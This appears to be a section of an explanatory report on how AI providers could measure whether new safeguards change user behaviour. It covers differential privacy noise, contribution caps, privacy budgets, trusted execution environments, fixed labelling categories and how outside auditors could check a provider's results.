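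Some changes in how people respond to a safeguard never appear in the provider's records. A company that uses Anthropic's API might have an employee check every email its agent drafts, then drop that check when a new safeguard arrives. Anthropic can't see human review that happens later in a customer's own systems, so its data would look the same before and after. Users can also shift work into a category that a study excludes. Anthropic's June 2026 analysis of Claude Code left out automated runs, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. If a safeguard led people to run more tasks unattended, a similar study would leave out those tasks just as supervision fell.

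### Differential privacy

Clio depends on models following instructions, so nobody can prove an upper limit on what its summaries reveal about a person. Differential privacy provides a limit by adding random noise to results. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition:

$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

Here *x* and *x′* are datasets that differ by one record, *M* is the procedure that produces the published result, and *E* is any set of possible results. Apart from a small allowance δ, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more noise.

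Suppose a company publishes the number of users who requested an irreversible action last month, counting each user at most once. The usual way to protect their privacy is to add a random number from a Laplace distribution centred on zero. At epsilon 1, this noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, which is 0.014 percent of a count of 10,000 but 47 percent of a count of 3.

Small counts are unreliable even without privacy noise. A count that averages 3 typically varies by about 1.7 through chance alone, and the noise raises this to about 2.2. For a count of 10,000, chance variation is about 100, and the noise makes no practical difference.

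### Contribution caps and repeated releases

The noise must be large enough to hide the most that any one person could add to the count. If the company counts actions instead of users and allows up to 20 per person, the standard deviation of the noise rises from 1.4 to 28. A lower cap reduces the noise but can hide a change in behavior. With a cap of 20, someone who goes from 20 irreversible actions a month to 40 adds 20 to the count both before and after the change. Raising the cap to 40 would capture the increase, but the standard deviation would double to about 57.

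Publishing results repeatedly also weakens the guarantee, because the epsilons add up when the same people appear in every release. After 26 weekly counts at epsilon 1, the total is 26, and the formula then allows a factor of about 200 billion, which is too large to be a useful limit. To keep the total at 1, the company could give each week an epsilon of 1/26, but the noise in each weekly count would then have a standard deviation of about 37.

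An analyst has to choose between weekly detail and precision because all the figures share one privacy budget. An event-study plot needs many weekly figures, while a single comparison needs only one count before launch and one after. Splitting an epsilon of 1 between two counts gives each a standard deviation of 2.8.

The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Urania produces Clio-style summaries with differential privacy, adding noise to the grouping, the group sizes and the keyword counts. It takes at most five keywords from each conversation and writes its summaries from the most common ones. Its guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so it is much weaker for someone with 30 conversations. Urania also chooses keywords from a fixed list, which may have no suitable word for a new kind of risky task.

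### Measuring each user's change in private

A better way to detect risk compensation is to calculate each person's change in behavior inside a protected system, before any data leaves it. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google already uses. A user's device encrypts data and attaches a list of permitted processing steps. The data can be decrypted only inside trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated systems that the operator can't look into. A language model can label text there, and analysts receive only differentially private totals.

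Google's system protects each upload separately, so it would protect users less well if an agent uploaded every session. But a device could store a label for each task, calculate the user's change after launch and upload only that number. Protecting the upload would then protect the user, if each person used only one device.

Suppose the outcome is the share of tasks that include an irreversible action. Each device calculates the change in that share from the month before launch to the month after, and limits it to between −20 and +20 percentage points. The secure system sums the changes, adds noise at epsilon 1, and divides by the number of users originally assigned to the group.

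| Users in the group | Sampling error | Privacy noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.71 points | 0.57 points |
| 5,000 | 0.07 points | 0.006 points |

The table gives standard deviations and assumes that individual changes vary by about 5 points. With 5,000 users, privacy adds almost nothing to the uncertainty, even though nobody at the company sees an individual's change. However, a 60-point rise in a user's share counts as a rise of only 20. Estimating *k* also requires the average level in the group without the safeguard, and measuring it uses more of the privacy budget (the total epsilon that the company allows).

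### Decisions to make before launch

The company has to choose its groups, dates and measures in advance because it can't keep going back to the data with new questions. According to *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's Private Safety Processing releases only safety signals that the company has defined beforehand. An analyst using a similar system would need to add an irreversibility signal before the safeguard launched.

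Fixed categories are also safer than groups that a model creates from the data. Anthropic warns that running its system twice on the same data produces different groups, so a group could grow after launch even if nobody's behaviour had changed. The labelling question needs an option such as "no irreversible action", because a model that must report a problem in every conversation will report one even where there is none.

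For each task, the company could store the assigned group, the week, a reversibility class from R0 to R4, and whether the action could affect colleagues or the public. It could then delete the request. These labels reveal much less than the original text, but they still need protection because they could identify someone at a small firm, where only one person may delete databases.

Deleting the text makes labelling errors permanent, because the company can't run a new labelling model on the old requests. If the company has to change models during the study, it should run both on new requests for several weeks to measure how their labels differ.

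Anthropic's terms for its interview studies let it combine people's answers with privacy-preserving summaries of their Claude use, and compare one person's answers across studies. A company could ask a small panel of similar volunteers for permission to read some of their requests and check the labels. Volunteers may write clearer or less sensitive requests than other people, so the labels' error rates in this sample would be only a guide to their error rates across all users.

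### Checking a provider's result

A published average gives outside researchers almost nothing to check. To assess a claim about risk compensation, they would need:

- The analysis plan, with proof that the company fixed it before launch
- The method of assigning the safeguard, and the number of users missing from each group
- The labelling question, model version and error rates
- The minimum group sizes, contribution caps, and epsilon for each release
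- Enough of the privacy budget to test placebo dates and outcomes of their own

Publishing epsilon doesn't weaken differential privacy, but details of other systems can be sensitive. Tamkin and colleagues withheld the number of groups Clio creates because knowing it could help people keep coordinated abuse too small to detect. A company could give such details to an auditor in confidence.

Labels are the hardest part to check when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's outside partners tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Analysts can also check labels against automatic records. In Anthropic's June study, more than 90 percent of sessions that a model labelled as creating or changing code also had code changes in the telemetry. An analyst could compare the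 label "sent an email" with the tool calls, although this wouldn't show whether the user had asked for the email.

Secure hardware can prove which program processed the data. Google publishes the software and processing rules for its system so that outsiders can inspect them. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) proposes similar evidence for work done by generative models. Shiina and colleagues' system also records the exact contents, recipient and stated reason for every disclosure in a log that the affected user can inspect. In their test, this added 0.44 percent to the time agents took to complete tasks.

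These proofs don't show that the input was complete or that the labels were right. If a company left out a week of sessions, the approved program would still run correctly but produce a wrong answer. An auditor could check for missing sessions by comparing the number of records processed with a separate count, such as the usage on customers' bills.
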